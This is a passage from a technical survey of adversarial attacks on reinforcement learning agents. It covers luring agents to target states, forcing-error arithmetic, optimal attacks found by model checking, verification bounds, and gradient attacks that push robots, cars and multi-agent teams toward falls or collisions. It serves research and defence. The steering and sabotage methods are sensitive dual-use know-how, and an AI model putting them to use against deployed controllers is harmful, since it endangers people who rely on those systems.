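Another useful control is random noise of the same size as the perturbation. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, found that adversarial perturbations often lowered an agent's reward only marginally more than random noise did. They called the lack of this comparison in earlier work a "serious methodological deficiency". Their result does not carry over directly to lures, because a lure depends on the victim's actions rather than its reward, and gradient-based perturbations changed those actions more often than noise of equal size did. Still, a noise control would show how many arrivals at the target state needed a planner.

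Zhao and colleagues later plotted success against time for what they call a time-bomb attack, in which the attacker perturbs one frame to change the action the victim takes a set number of steps later. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, success varied with the game and the victim's training algorithm. With an $\epsilon$ above 0.7, it was consistently above 70 per cent. An $\epsilon$ of 0.7 is a hundred times the 0.007 that Lin and colleagues allowed, and is large enough to turn a dark pixel bright. Success is also easier to achieve than with a lure, because almost anything that sets the victim on a different path will change some of its later actions, whereas a lure has to bring it to a particular state. Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as a general case of the enchanting attack, but their curve can't substitute for a replication of it.

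### Random targets and dangerous ones

Random targets have the advantage of always being reachable by some sequence of actions. But random play reaches some states far more often than others, and these are also the easiest for an attacker to reach.

In the toy Pong game, each action moves the paddle up or down by 1. After 40 random actions, the paddle is typically only about 6 from where it started, though it could be up to 40 away. It ends up 20 or more above its starting height about once in 900 tries. About 138 billion action sequences return the paddle to its starting height, while only one takes it 40 above it.

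This also helps the planner. Its first round presumably draws 2,000 sequences with all actions equally likely, which is how the experimenters produced the target. About 250 of these will reach the target if it is the starting height, but almost certainly none will if it is height 40, so the search has to get closer to it over the later rounds.

An attacker who wants to cause harm may need to lure the agent into a state that random play almost never reaches. In Freeway, the player earns a reward by crossing a road to the top lane. Oh and colleagues found that an agent exploring at random stayed near the bottom and took about 460,000 steps to earn its first reward, while an agent that sought out rarely visited frames took 86 steps. So a state can be reachable within 86 steps and still hardly ever come up as a random target.

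Some random targets are harmful, though. In Pong, a paddle that moves at random often misses the ball, so some of the targets must be states in which the player has just lost a point. Lin and colleagues do not report the attack's success rate on these targets separately.

Later researchers have deliberately chosen harmful targets. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attack that alters the environment's dynamics to turn over a one-legged simulated robot or drive a car off the road into obstacles. It reports the remaining distance to the target state instead of a success rate, and finds that a trained attacker gets closer than a random search. *Less is More* (2024), an attack on simulated driving agents, counts collisions. In most of its tests, more than 70 per cent of episodes ended in a collision after the attacker had perturbed three or four steps,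 about a tenth of the episode. The enchanting attack has a similar success rate, but a collision is an outcome that a trained driver avoids, and it can be counted without judging whether two images are alike. The attacker also has much more freedom, because any collision at any moment counts, whereas the enchanting attack aims for a single target frame at a fixed step.

### How forcing errors add up

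Luring an agent over many steps requires many successful perturbations, and *Less is More* notes that methods for generating perturbations can't guarantee success every time. Suppose the attacker makes one plan at the start and never revises it, and each action comes out as planned with probability $p$. If failures are independent, a plan of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $p^H$. At 99 per cent per step, that is 67 per cent over 40 steps and 30 per cent over 120. At 95 per cent per step, it is 13 per cent over 40 steps. To reach 70 per cent over 40 steps, the attacker would need 99.1 per cent reliability at every step.

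If the victim would take the planned action anyway at half the steps, and the attack forces that action 95 per cent of the time at the others, the average reliability per step rises to 97.5 per cent. A blind plan of 40 steps then succeeds about 36 per cent of the time.

Replanning helps much more if the target can be reached with steps to spare. The table shows the chance of reaching each of three targets in exactly 40 steps of the toy game, when each perturbation works 95 per cent of the time and a failure moves the paddle the wrong way.

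| Target height | Moves required | Following one plan blindly | Replanning after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 up, 10 down | 26% | 95% |
| 38 | 39 up, 1 down | 14% | 39% |
| 40 | 40 up | 13% | 13% |

For height 20, even the blind plan succeeds more than 13 per cent of the time, because a failed move up and a failed move down cancel out. An attacker who replans can bring the paddle to height 20 early and keep it nearby, so success depends almost entirely on the last move. Replanning doesn't help for height 40, because every move has to succeed.

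Random play rarely takes the paddle far, so most random targets are more like height 20 than height 40. An attacker who succeeds 95 per cent of the time on such targets may succeed only 13 per cent of the time on an extreme one, with the same perturbations and the same victim. A high success rate on random targets is therefore a poor measure of how reliably the attacker can force an action, which Lin and colleagues do not report separately.

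Real games are less forgiving than this one because a player can move a paddle back but can't recover a ball that has passed it. The attack's failures may also cluster, because a victim that strongly prefers one action near a hazard may withstand several perturbations in a row. This would hinder the attacker most when luring the victim toward dangerous states.

### What a sound report would contain

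A sound report would define success as reaching the state the attacker wants, such as a paddle within two pixels of a chosen height or a car at a chosen junction. In an Atari game, experimenters can read such positions from the emulator's memory. If they measure the distance between images instead, they should publish the exact formula, the pixel scale and the full distribution of distances, so that readers can apply their own tolerance.

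Evaluators should also run the same starting points and targets with no attack, with random noise of the same size, and with direct control of the victim's actions. Direct control shows how well the planner would do if every attempt to force an action succeeded. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares a driving agent's path under attack with its paths under no attack and under a random pattern. *RAT* reports success rates with standard deviations, includes a random-perturbation baseline, and judges success by thresholds set for each task.

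Researchers should report the number of trials and a margin of error with each success rate, for every game, victim and horizon. They should also report results separately for each starting point, since Zhao and colleagues found that an attack's effect depends heavily on the state in which it begins. A curve of success over horizons is more useful than a single number, because success may not fall steadily as the horizon grows. Buddareddygari and colleagues came closest to their target with a window of 25 steps, and did worse with both 15 and 30. Rare and dangerous targets should be plotted separately.

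Experimenters should report how often the attack forced the planned action when the victim preferred a different one, and how far the predicted frames were from the real ones at each prediction horizon. Readers could then tell whether a lure failed because the attacker mispredicted the game or because the victim did not take the planned action.

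## Which states can an attacker reach, and can this be computed?

The states an attacker can reach depend on which actions it can force the agent to take along the way. The enchanting attack's planner does not account for this limit. If the environment is small enough to list every state, and the attacker knows which actions it can force in each one, the highest possible chance of reaching a target is routine to calculate. For large networks, finding those actions is the hard part.

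### The attacker as a restricted controller

For a victim that always responds to the same observation with the same action, the forceable action set in state $s$ follows directly from the permitted observations $B(s)$:

$$F(s) = \{\pi(\hat{s}) : \hat{s} \in B(s)\}$$

The victim's own choice is always in $F(s)$, because the attacker can leave the observation unchanged. A larger perturbation budget can add actions to the set but never removes any.

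The environment responds only to the action, whichever perturbation caused it, so an attacker who alters observations has the same power as someone who controls the victim directly but can only pick actions from $F(s)$. If the victim draws its actions at random, the attacker chooses among the probability distributions $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$ instead.

Let $V_h(s)$ be the highest probability with which the attacker can bring the victim from $s$ to the target within $h$ steps. It equals 1 if $s$ is already a target state. For every other state, $V_0(s) = 0$ and

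$$V_h(s) = \max_{a \in F(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V_{h-1}(s')$$

The attacker computes $V_1$ for every state, uses it to compute $V_2$, and continues up to the horizon $H$. The attacker forces the action that achieves the maximum.

### A corridor with a trap

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 2, and there is a trap in cell 4. The agent's own policy always moves left, away from the trap. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. If the attacker can force "right" in cells 2 and 3, the recursion gives these probabilities of reaching the trap:

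| Steps left | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.9963 | 0.9999 |

For example, suppose the agent is in cell 2 with three steps left. The move right succeeds with probability 0.9 and puts the agent in cell 3 with two steps left. Otherwise, the agent stays in cell 2 with two steps left. The total probability is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.972$.

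If no permitted perturbation can force "right" in cell 3, the probability of reaching the trap falls to 0, however long the attacker keeps trying. Replanning would not help, because the enchanting attack's planner would keep returning the same two moves to the right.

Cell 3 protects the trap because every route to the trap passes through it, so the defender can ignore cell 2. In a more open environment, the unforceable states must block every route. To seal off one side of a 10-by-10 grid, the defender would need a line of ten such cells.

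The protection also depends on the action being impossible. Suppose the victim draws its actions at random, and the best perturbation in cell 3 raises the probability of "right" to only 5 per cent. The attacker can keep sending the agent back to cell 3 to try again, so the agent falls into the trap with a probability of about 60 per cent within 40 steps and 90 per cent within 100. The protection would fail in the same way if a failed move sometimes carried the agent forward.

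### The attacker's own decision process

The same reasoning works for goals other than reaching a state. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper on the state-adversarial process already contained a similar recursion for an attacker who wants to minimise the victim's return. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to any reward the attacker chooses, and to attackers who can also change the true state, the action or the victim's reward.

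McMahan and colleagues divide each time step into stages. The environment produces a state, which the attacker may alter. The victim then receives an observation, which the attacker may also alter, and the same applies to the action and the reward. In the attacker's decision problem, the state at each stage is the record of the current step so far, and the actions are the permitted alterations. Because the victim's policy is fixed, this problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. They proved that its optimal policy is an optimal attack, and that the attacker needs neither randomness nor memory of earlier steps.

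The attacker's reward can be 1 for every action that matches a target policy, or 1 for arriving at a target state. Discounting matters for a target state because, according to *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026), the maximal probability of reaching a goal equals the optimal value only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the attacker would prefer a 70 per cent chance of arriving in two steps to the certainty of arriving in ten.

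The proof assumes that the victim's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation. It also covers a victim that remembers a limited stretch of its past, but this makes the decision process larger. The attacker must see the true state and everything the victim sees and does. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute the attack by planning. Otherwise, the attacker can learn it by trial and error against the victim, as later attackers trained by reinforcement learning do.

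The computing time is polynomial in the size of the original problem, provided that the states, observations, actions and rewards take finitely many values. The computation can still be impractical, because the size refers to complete tables. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, an Atari agent's stack of four frames has about $10^{67,970}$ possible values.

McMahan and colleagues also have a result that does not require tables, but both the environment and the victim's policy must be linear. The separate stages keep the transitions linear, whereas a single transition from one state to the next would be quadratic because it would multiply the victim's probabilities by the environment's. Neural network victims do not meet the linearity condition.

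Their experiment used a 10-by-10 grid in which the victim had 20 steps to walk from one corner to the opposite one. It earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered lava. Without an attack, its total was 3. The attacker could interfere only in two regions near the other corners. The best attack on the victim's observations reduced its total to −100, equivalent to five lava penalties, and the best attack on its actions reduced it to −160, equivalent to eight. An attacker who alters observations can only cause moves that the victim's policy would make in some cell, while one who alters actions can choose any move. A different policy, which took the victim between the two regions, still earned 3 under the strongest attack.

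### Checking every attack in a small model

Probabilistic model checkers compute how likely a system with random behavior is to satisfy a stated property. The property can describe a single state or a sequence of events. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of reaching a goal without colliding on the way.

Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, used this to find the best possible attack on several small agents trained with deep Q-learning. Their method works as follows:

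1. In the starting state, feed the victim every permitted version of its input and record the actions it takes. This gives the forceable set.
2. Add every state to which those actions can lead, and repeat until no new states appear.
3. Use the model checker Storm to compute the maximal probability of the property over all choices of forceable actions.
4. Read off the action to force in each state, along with a perturbation that forces it.

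Most of the tests involved a taxi that must complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Its tank holds ten units. The attacker could change one number in the taxi's input by at most one or two units. Gross and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two gradient attacks, one on the same number and one on the whole input. The table shows cases in which the outcome never occurred without an attack.

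| Number altered | Largest change | Outcome the attacker wants | Optimal attack | Gradient, one number | Gradient, whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: "done" flag | 1 | Drives forever with a passenger after one job | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Taxi: "done" flag | 1 | Drives forever without a passenger after one job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi: fuel gauge | 2 | Runs out of fuel with a passenger | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
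| Taxi: vertical position | 2 | Runs out of fuel with a passenger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stock trader: selling price | 1 | Goes bankrupt | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0 |

Someone who tested the fuel gauge's taxi only with the gradient attack on the whole input would have concluded that it never strands a passenger, but another attack makes it strand one every time. By contrast, the optimal attack's 0 in the second row is a proof that no one-unit change to the "done" flag can ever produce that outcome, though it does not cover changes to other inputs.

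In two further tasks, the optimal attack raised the probability of a collision within 100 steps to 0.87 and of a power blackout to 0.97. The paper lists the original probabilities as 0.1 and 0.2, but its figures for the size of the effect imply about 0.01 and 0.02. In both tasks, the gradient attack on the whole input did about as well as the optimal attack on one number.

Each optimal attack took 2 to 65 seconds to compute on a laptop. The main obstacle is memory, because the model checker must store every state that any combination of forced actions can reach. The gradient attacks need less memory because they fix one action per state. Even for the gradient attacks, Gross and colleagues replaced the Atari game Freeway with a simplified version with fewer pixels.

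### Finding the forceable actions of a large network

When the attacker can change one integer by at most 1, there are only three inputs to try in each state. With ten such integers, there are 59,049. In the newest frame of an Atari game, each of the 7,056 pixels can go up one brightness level, go down one, or stay the same, which gives more than $10^{3,366}$ combinations.

Neural network verifiers can check whether any input in a given region makes the network produce a given output, without trying every input. For a lure, they check whether $B(s)$ contains an observation that triggers a particular action. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Exact solvers can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

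Faster verifiers compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole region. If the upper bound on one action's score is below the lower bound on another's, the first action is not forceable. If the bounds overlap, the test is inconclusive. Attacks can prove that an action is forceable by finding a perturbation that works, but a failed search does not rule the action out.

Running the recursion with only the actions that attacks have forced gives a lower bound on the chance of reaching the target. Running it with every action that the verifier could not exclude gives an upper bound. If no attack has forced "right" in cell 3 of the corridor but the verifier could not exclude it, we know only that the attacker's chance of reaching the target in four steps is between 0 and 0.9963.

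Zhang and colleagues measured how often a verifier could prove that no perturbation of one brightness level (1/255) would change a DQN agent's action. On four Atari games, the rate was 0 per cent for ordinary agents and between 96.9 and 100 per cent for agents whose training used the verifier's kind of bounds to make them resist perturbations.

A rate of 0 does not show that an attacker can force the actions. One of their Pong agents also had a rate of 0 but kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step gradient attack. Either its actions were hard to change and the bounds were too loose to prove it, or a stronger attack would have changed them. Their test was also stricter than a defense against a lure needs to be. To protect the corridor's trap, it is enough to prove that the attacker cannot force "right" in cell 3, even if the attacker can force anything else.

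A high certification rate can also mislead. In Pong, the verifier certified every action, so the game runs the same way under any attack of that size. In Freeway, it certified 99.5 per cent, which would leave ten uncertified actions in a game of 2,000 decisions. If the attacker can change one of them, the victim may leave the path on which Zhang and colleagues measured the rate, and nothing is known about its actions after that.

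A more ambitious approach maps all the inputs that trigger a given action. One could then tell whether the action is forceable in any given state $s$ by checking whether $B(s)$ overlaps the mapped region. Marzari and colleagues note that exact mapping is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic problem. On a benchmark network for avoiding aircraft collisions, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A sampling method took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5 per cent of the region, with an error of 0.06 per cent. The part it missed could still contain inputs that an attacker can use. The benchmarks in the survey are small, fully connected networks for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and none of them takes camera images.

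### What a certificate can rule out over time

Each forced action leads to new states, so the states an attacker can reach also depend on which actions can be forced there. *CROP* (2021) certifies how much reward an agent will still collect under attack by building a search tree. The tree branches on every action that a perturbation within the budget might cause, and it grows until the game ends or it reaches the horizon. The same tree could show whether any branch reaches a target state. But with two possible actions per step, a tree of 40 steps has about a trillion branches.

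For continuous systems such as robots, verifiers usually track a region of states instead of separate paths. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts with a box of possible states, computes a box guaranteed to contain every state one step later, and repeats. To account for an attacker, each new box must also contain every state that a permitted perturbation could produce. If no box up to step $H$ touches the target, no attack within the budget can reach it by then.

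Each box is somewhat too large, and the excess compounds. If every step makes the box 5 per cent wider than necessary, after 40 steps it is about seven times as wide as necessary. It may then overlap a target that the victim could never reach. Verifiers can split the boxes into smaller ones to get tighter bounds, but this takes many more computations.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, cover an unlimited number of steps by looking for a range of measurements that the system can never leave. They guess a range, use a verifier to bound the network's actions within it, and compute how far those actions and the attacker's perturbations could push the system. If the result lies within the guessed range, the guess was right. Otherwise they enlarge the range and try again.

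They tested this on a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart, with an attacker who alters the measured angle of the pole. When they required the true angle to stay within 0.70 degrees, their method could certify safety against perturbations 5.3 times as large as those a standard control theory method could handle.

They also compared a planned attack with random noise, using perturbations of up to 0.07 degrees. Random noise never tilted the pole by more than about 0.07 degrees in a million steps. The planned attack tilted it by 0.44 degrees within 2,500 steps by timing its perturbations to the system's natural rhythm, as someone does when pushing a swing. The worst-case tilt at this perturbation size is therefore between the 0.44 degrees the attack achieved and the 0.70 degrees the certificate allows.

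The certificate rules out every target beyond its limit, but an attacker may still be able to steer the system to a chosen point within it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the certificate guarantees only that the pole stays within bounds, not that it settles. Failure to find a certificate does not prove that an attack exists.

These guarantees also depend on the model of the physical system. When Wang and colleagues had to learn the model from data, they estimated its error by refitting it to 100 resampled data sets and taking the largest deviation. They say only that this bound holds with high probability in practice. Marzari and colleagues list inaccurate models and changing conditions among the field's open problems. If the system uses camera images, the network that estimates the state from them must also be verified. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses a verifier to bound the error an attack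 can cause in such an estimate, and passes the bound to a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

The difficulty of the computation also depends on whether the attacker can change the perturbation from one step to the next. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) computed how far the error rates of an agent's noisy sensors could shift before performance dropped below a set level, for agents with limited memory. This takes polynomial time if the shift may depend on what the agent has already seen, but is NP-hard if the shift must stay the same throughout.

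One of their examples is a rover that checks the size and texture of sand before crossing it. It can cross large smooth grains or small angular ones, but the sand ahead is large and angular. If the rover has correctly seen that the grains are large, misreading them as smooth makes it drive into the sand. If it has mistaken them for small, the same misreading makes it take a safe detour. An attacker who knows which size the rover perceived can therefore cause the texture error only when it does harm, which is impossible for an attacker who must fix the error rate in advance.

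An attacker who paints a pattern on the road is committed to one choice, while an attacker inside the sensor feed can adapt at every step. The adaptive attacker can do everything the committed one can, so a guarantee against the adaptive attacker also covers the committed one, though it may be stricter than necessary. Kraske and colleagues ran their algorithms on problems with tens of thousands of states.

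## How are agents with continuous actions steered through a learned dynamics model?

Most robots and vehicles have continuous controls. A walking robot's policy, for example, outputs a torque for every joint, and each torque can take any value within a range, so the attacker has no list of actions to force. But continuous control also helps the attacker, because a torque or steering angle usually shifts a little with every small change in the input, whereas a game-playing agent keeps its choice until a perturbation is large enough to flip it. A neural network that predicts the next state from the action is smooth in the same way. The attacker can therefore connect the policy to this network and calculate how each number in the observation affects the predicted state.

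With gradients, the attacker can search over perturbations directly, which merges the enchanting attack's two stages, planning actions and forcing them. The search includes only actions that the victim would take after some permitted perturbation, so the plan cannot depend on actions the attacker cannot force.

### Gradients through the policy and the model

Suppose a car measures its distance $x$ from the centre of its lane, in metres, with positive values to the right. At each step, its policy moves it back by half of the measured distance. The attacker can shift the measurement by $\delta$, up to 0.2 metres either way. The action is then $a = -0.5(x+\delta)$, and the next position is

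$$x' = x + a = 0.5x - 0.5\delta$$

The attacker wants the car at position $g$ and minimises $(x'-g)^2$. The derivative with respect to the perturbation has three factors:

$$\frac{\partial (x'-g)^2}{\partial \delta} = 2(x'-g) \times 1 \times (-0.5)$$

The first factor is how the position affects the squared distance. The second, which comes from the dynamics model, is how the action affects the position. The third, which comes from the victim's policy, is how the measurement affects the action.

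If the car is in the centre and the target is 0.15 metres to the right, the derivative at $\delta = 0$ is $2 \times (-0.15) \times 1 \times (-0.5) = 0.15$. The derivative is positive, so the attacker lowers $\delta$. The agent then observes the car too far to the left and steers right. Projected gradient descent repeats such steps and clips $\delta$ whenever it exceeds the budget. Here $\delta$ ends at −0.2, which moves the car to 0.10 metres. The same perturbation at the next step moves it to 0.15, and a perturbation of −0.15 then holds it there.

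The actions the attacker can force now form an interval. When the car is at the centre, the attacker can make it move any distance up to 0.1 metres left or right. The attacker can never push the car more than 0.2 metres from the centre, because at that distance the largest perturbation only shifts the car's observed position to the centre. For a real robot, the second and third factors become matrices, with one entry for each pair of numbers.

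### Planning several steps ahead

Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, introduced the first attack of this kind. It has two steps. The attacker first fits a dynamics model $f$ to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The attacker then chooses perturbations for the next $T$ steps that keep the predicted states as close as possible to a target state $s_g$:

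$$\min_{\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+T-1}} \sum_{k=t}^{t+T-1} d(\hat{s}_{k+1}, s_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{s}_{k+1} = f(\hat{s}_k, \pi(\hat{s}_k+\delta_k)), \;\; \|\delta_k\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the current true state, $d$ measures distance, and the attacker solves the problem by projected gradient descent.

The enchanting attack compares only the final frame with the target. Summing the distance to the target over all steps instead favours plans that approach the target early and stay near it. This suits an attacker who wants to topple a robot and keep it down, but works much less well when the attacker must first lead the victim away from the target to get around an obstacle.

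How far ahead the attacker needs to look depends on how quickly the victim corrects its errors. In the lane example, a perturbation moves the car by half the perturbation's size at the next step, and the effect halves with every step after that. After five more steps only a sixty-fourth of the perturbation is left, so a long horizon adds little. When a walking robot has begun to tip over, the effect of a small push grows from step to step, and looking further ahead helps much more. Errors in the model's predictions can grow in the same way.

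Weng and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart, swimming as a fish, and walking with two simulated bodies, Walker and Humanoid. They report that it was much more effective and efficient than attacks without a model, both at degrading performance and at driving the agents to unsafe states. The result on unsafe states is the relevant one for luring. It shows that prediction helps, since the other attacks could not predict where an action would lead, but it does not show how precisely an attacker can control which state the victim reaches.

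### Bringing down a team by misleading one member

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness of Cooperative MARL*, extended the method to teams of agents that share a reward. (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning.) Their teams are MuJoCo robots whose joints several agents control between them. In the task "Ant (4x2)", for example, four agents control two joints each of a four-legged robot. Their attack, c-MBA, perturbs the observations of some agents to bring the whole robot closer to a failure state:

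$$\min_{\delta} \; d\big(f(s_t, a_t), s_{fail}\big) \quad \text{with} \quad a^i_t = \pi^i(s^i_t + \delta^i), \;\; \|\delta^i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The index $i$ runs over the agents, and $\delta^i$ is zero for every agent the attacker does not disturb. The model $f$ takes all agents' actions as input, so the attacker can account for the undisturbed teammates' next actions. Unlike Weng and colleagues' attack, c-MBA looks only one step ahead. It takes 30 gradient steps per decision, which is far less computation than the enchanting attack's search requires.

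Pham and colleagues chose the failure states by hand and say they have no general procedure for doing so. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, they set the target body height to 0, since the episode ends when the robot falls. For the ant and HalfCheetah, which should run as fast as possible, they set the target forward or horizontal velocity to 0. Each target specifies only one or two numbers, so many different states match it.

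They compared c-MBA with two kinds of random noise and with an attack that they adapted from earlier work on teams. The adapted attack trains a saboteur for a million steps to replace one agent and minimise the team's reward, then uses gradient sign steps to make the real agent act like the saboteur. In one ant episode, with a budget of 0.1 and one agent under attack, the results were:

| Attack | Steps completed | Team reward |
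|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2,646 |
| Uniform noise | 1,000 | 1,664 |
| Gaussian noise | 891 | 1,548 |
| Imitating a saboteur | 1,000 | 903 |
| c-MBA | 738 | 367 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the length of this c-MBA episode as 409 or 440 steps. The episode ended early because the ant flipped over. The attacker's target was zero velocity, not a flip, though an ant on its back may well meet that target. Uniform noise alone reduced the reward by 37 per cent.

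With a perturbation limit of 0.05, c-MBA reduced the ant team's reward by 42 per cent more than the saboteur attack did, 340 per cent more than Gaussian noise and 573 per cent more than uniform noise. When Pham and colleagues attacked two of the four agents, c-MBA did best in five of six settings. However, the saboteur attack was not always a strong baseline. In HalfCheetah with six agents, when the limit applied to the total change to the observation instead of the change to each number, Gaussian noise lowered the reward nearly twice as much as the saboteur attack did.

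According to the abstract, c-MBA consistently outperforms the other attacks in all tested environments, but in the appendix's results for Walker2d, the saboteur attack did better at budgets up to 0.2. Walker2d was the only task in which the target was an accident.

The one-step horizon may explain this. A force changes a body's velocity at once, but its position only gradually. If a perturbation adds a downward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and each step lasts a hundredth of a second, then after one step the velocity has changed by a hundredth of a metre per second, but the height by only 0.05 millimetres. After 20 steps the height has changed by 2 centimetres. An attacker who looks one step ahead can therefore see a clear effect on speed but almost no sign of a fall, whereas the saboteur has learned from whole episodes.

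Another experiment suggests that the distance to the target state after one step is a poor guide to how much damage an attack does. Pham and colleagues let the attacker choose a different agent to perturb at each step. A greedy version tried the attack on every possible choice of agents and kept the one that brought the predicted state closest to the target. In most cases it did worse than attacking the same agent throughout.

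Learning which agents to attack worked better. The attacker trains a small network to divide the perturbation among the agents, adjusting the network and the perturbation together by gradient descent, and then attacks the agents with the largest shares. In HalfCheetah with six agents and a budget of 0.05, this lowered the reward by 33 per cent more than attacking a fixed agent and 35 per cent more than greedy selection. But the attacker must see every agent's observations to use this method.

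### How accurate does the model have to be?

Pham and colleagues repeated the attack on one ant agent, using three dynamics models of different quality. They measured each model's squared prediction error on 100,000 test samples. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training samples | Epochs | Test error | Share of the untrained model's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.24 | – |
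| 0.2 million | 1 | 0.79 | 36% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.69 | 44% |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.33 | 73% |

The attack worked about as well with the least accurate of the three trained models as with the other two, even though that model's error was more than twice the best model's. By contrast, the enchanting attack's plan can fail if the prediction model misplaces a character or fails to predict an enemy.

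The prediction horizon probably explains part of the difference. The enchanting attack predicts up to 120 steps ahead, while the ant's attacker predicts only one, so its errors don't accumulate.

How accurate the model must be also depends on how far away the target is. Suppose the attacker in the lane example has a model that underestimates the effect of steering by half. If the target is a metre to the right, far out of reach, the attacker would choose the largest perturbation, −0.2, at every step with either this model or a correct one, because only the sign of the gradient matters. But if the target is 0.12 metres to the right, an attacker with the correct model brings the car there in two steps and holds it, while with the faulty model the car swings between 0.10 and 0.14 metres indefinitely. Zero velocity is a distant target for a robot in full motion, so a rough model may be enough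 to slow it down, but might not be enough to stop it at a chosen spot.

The kind of state that the model predicts may also matter. The ant's velocity is a number in its observation, so the model is less likely to miss it than a video model is to miss a small object. Pham and colleagues report only the test error averaged over the whole observation, so even the worst model may have predicted the velocity well.

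The experiment also compared the three models only by the team's reward, so it shows that a crude model is good enough to do damage in this task, but not that it can steer the victim to a chosen state. It did not include an attack with the untrained model. If that attack had lowered the reward as much, the damage would have come from using the victim's gradients, not from anything the model had learned about the ant's movement. A test of steering would measure how close the victim came to several different targets with each model.

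*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that gradient methods borrowed from image classification treat each time step as independent, so they fail to find perturbations that lower the long-term reward. It also criticises these methods for perturbing every state alike, although a robot's policy may depend on only a few variables, such as certain joint angles. A dynamics model partly solves the first problem, but a one-step model still ignores everything after the next state.

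### Attacking a safe controller without querying it

Both attacks above need the gradients of the victim's policy. Pham and colleagues note that an attacker without access to the network could estimate them by changing one input number at a time and watching how the action changes. With 30 numbers in the observation and 30 gradient steps, that would take over 900 queries per decision. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* avoids queries by replacing the victim with a stand-in during the search.

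Its victims are agents trained with safe reinforcement learning, which gives each transition a safety cost as well as a reward. Training maximises the expected total reward, $J_r(\pi)$, while keeping the expected total cost, $J_c(\pi)$, at or below a limit $d$. The attacker wants to raise the true cost as far as possible but doesn't know how the victim's designers defined it.

The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior, about 6,000 transitions in all, and needs a copy of the task environment that pays the task reward. In the main experiments, each victim supplied the recordings itself. The attacker then prepares three models:

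1. Fit a small dynamics model $f$ to the recordings. It predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action.
2. Let a learner practise the task in the attacker's own environment for 20 episodes and collect the observations it encounters.
3. Train a constraint model $\hat{c}$ to output −1 for observations from the safe recordings and +1 for observations from the learner.
4. Improve the learner, using the task reward and a penalty wherever $\hat{c}$ is positive.
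5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 once, then freeze all three models. The learner's final policy, $\hat{\pi}$, becomes the stand-in for the victim.

The idea behind the third step is that an agent still learning to obey a rule will visit places that a safe expert avoids. Because the training minimises squared error, the ideal score of an observation depends on how often it appears in each group:

$$\hat{c}(o) = \frac{p_L(o) - p_E(o)}{p_L(o) + p_E(o)}$$

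where $p_L$ is its frequency among the learner's observations and $p_E$ its frequency among the expert's. An observation that is three times as common for the learner scores 0.5, and one that only the learner encounters scores 1.

The score therefore measures how much an observation differs from the recordings, so clumsy but harmless behavior could score as high as a collision. The paper acknowledges that telling two policies apart and recognizing real violations are separate tasks, and it uses the true safety cost only to evaluate the attack. The learner trains for 12,000 steps in total, compared with a million for Pham and colleagues' saboteur, so much of the difference between the learner and the expert may be due to the learner's lack of skill.

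During the attack, the attacker reads the victim's true observation $o_t$ and solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; \hat{c}\big(f(o_t, \hat{\pi}(o_t+\delta))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

with 25 projected gradient steps. The victim then receives $o_t + \delta$, and the attacker starts again from the next observation. The calculation never uses the victim's response, so the attack succeeds only to the extent that the victim reacts to the false input as the stand-in would.

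This is plausible in the lane example, because any competent driver who believes the car is too far left will steer right, even if different drivers steer by different amounts. The stand-in only needs to match the direction of the victim's response if the attacker just wants the car to leave its lane, but it must also match the size of the response if the attacker wants the car at an exact position.

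The stand-in is given the false observation, but the dynamics model must be given the true one to predict the next state correctly. Suppose the car is in the centre of its lane and the attacker, who wants it to move right, shifts the measured position by +0.2 metres. If the dynamics model also received the false position, it would start from 0.2, subtract the car's correction of 0.1, and predict that the car would end up 0.1 metres to the right of centre. The correction would actually move the car 0.1 metres to the left of centre.

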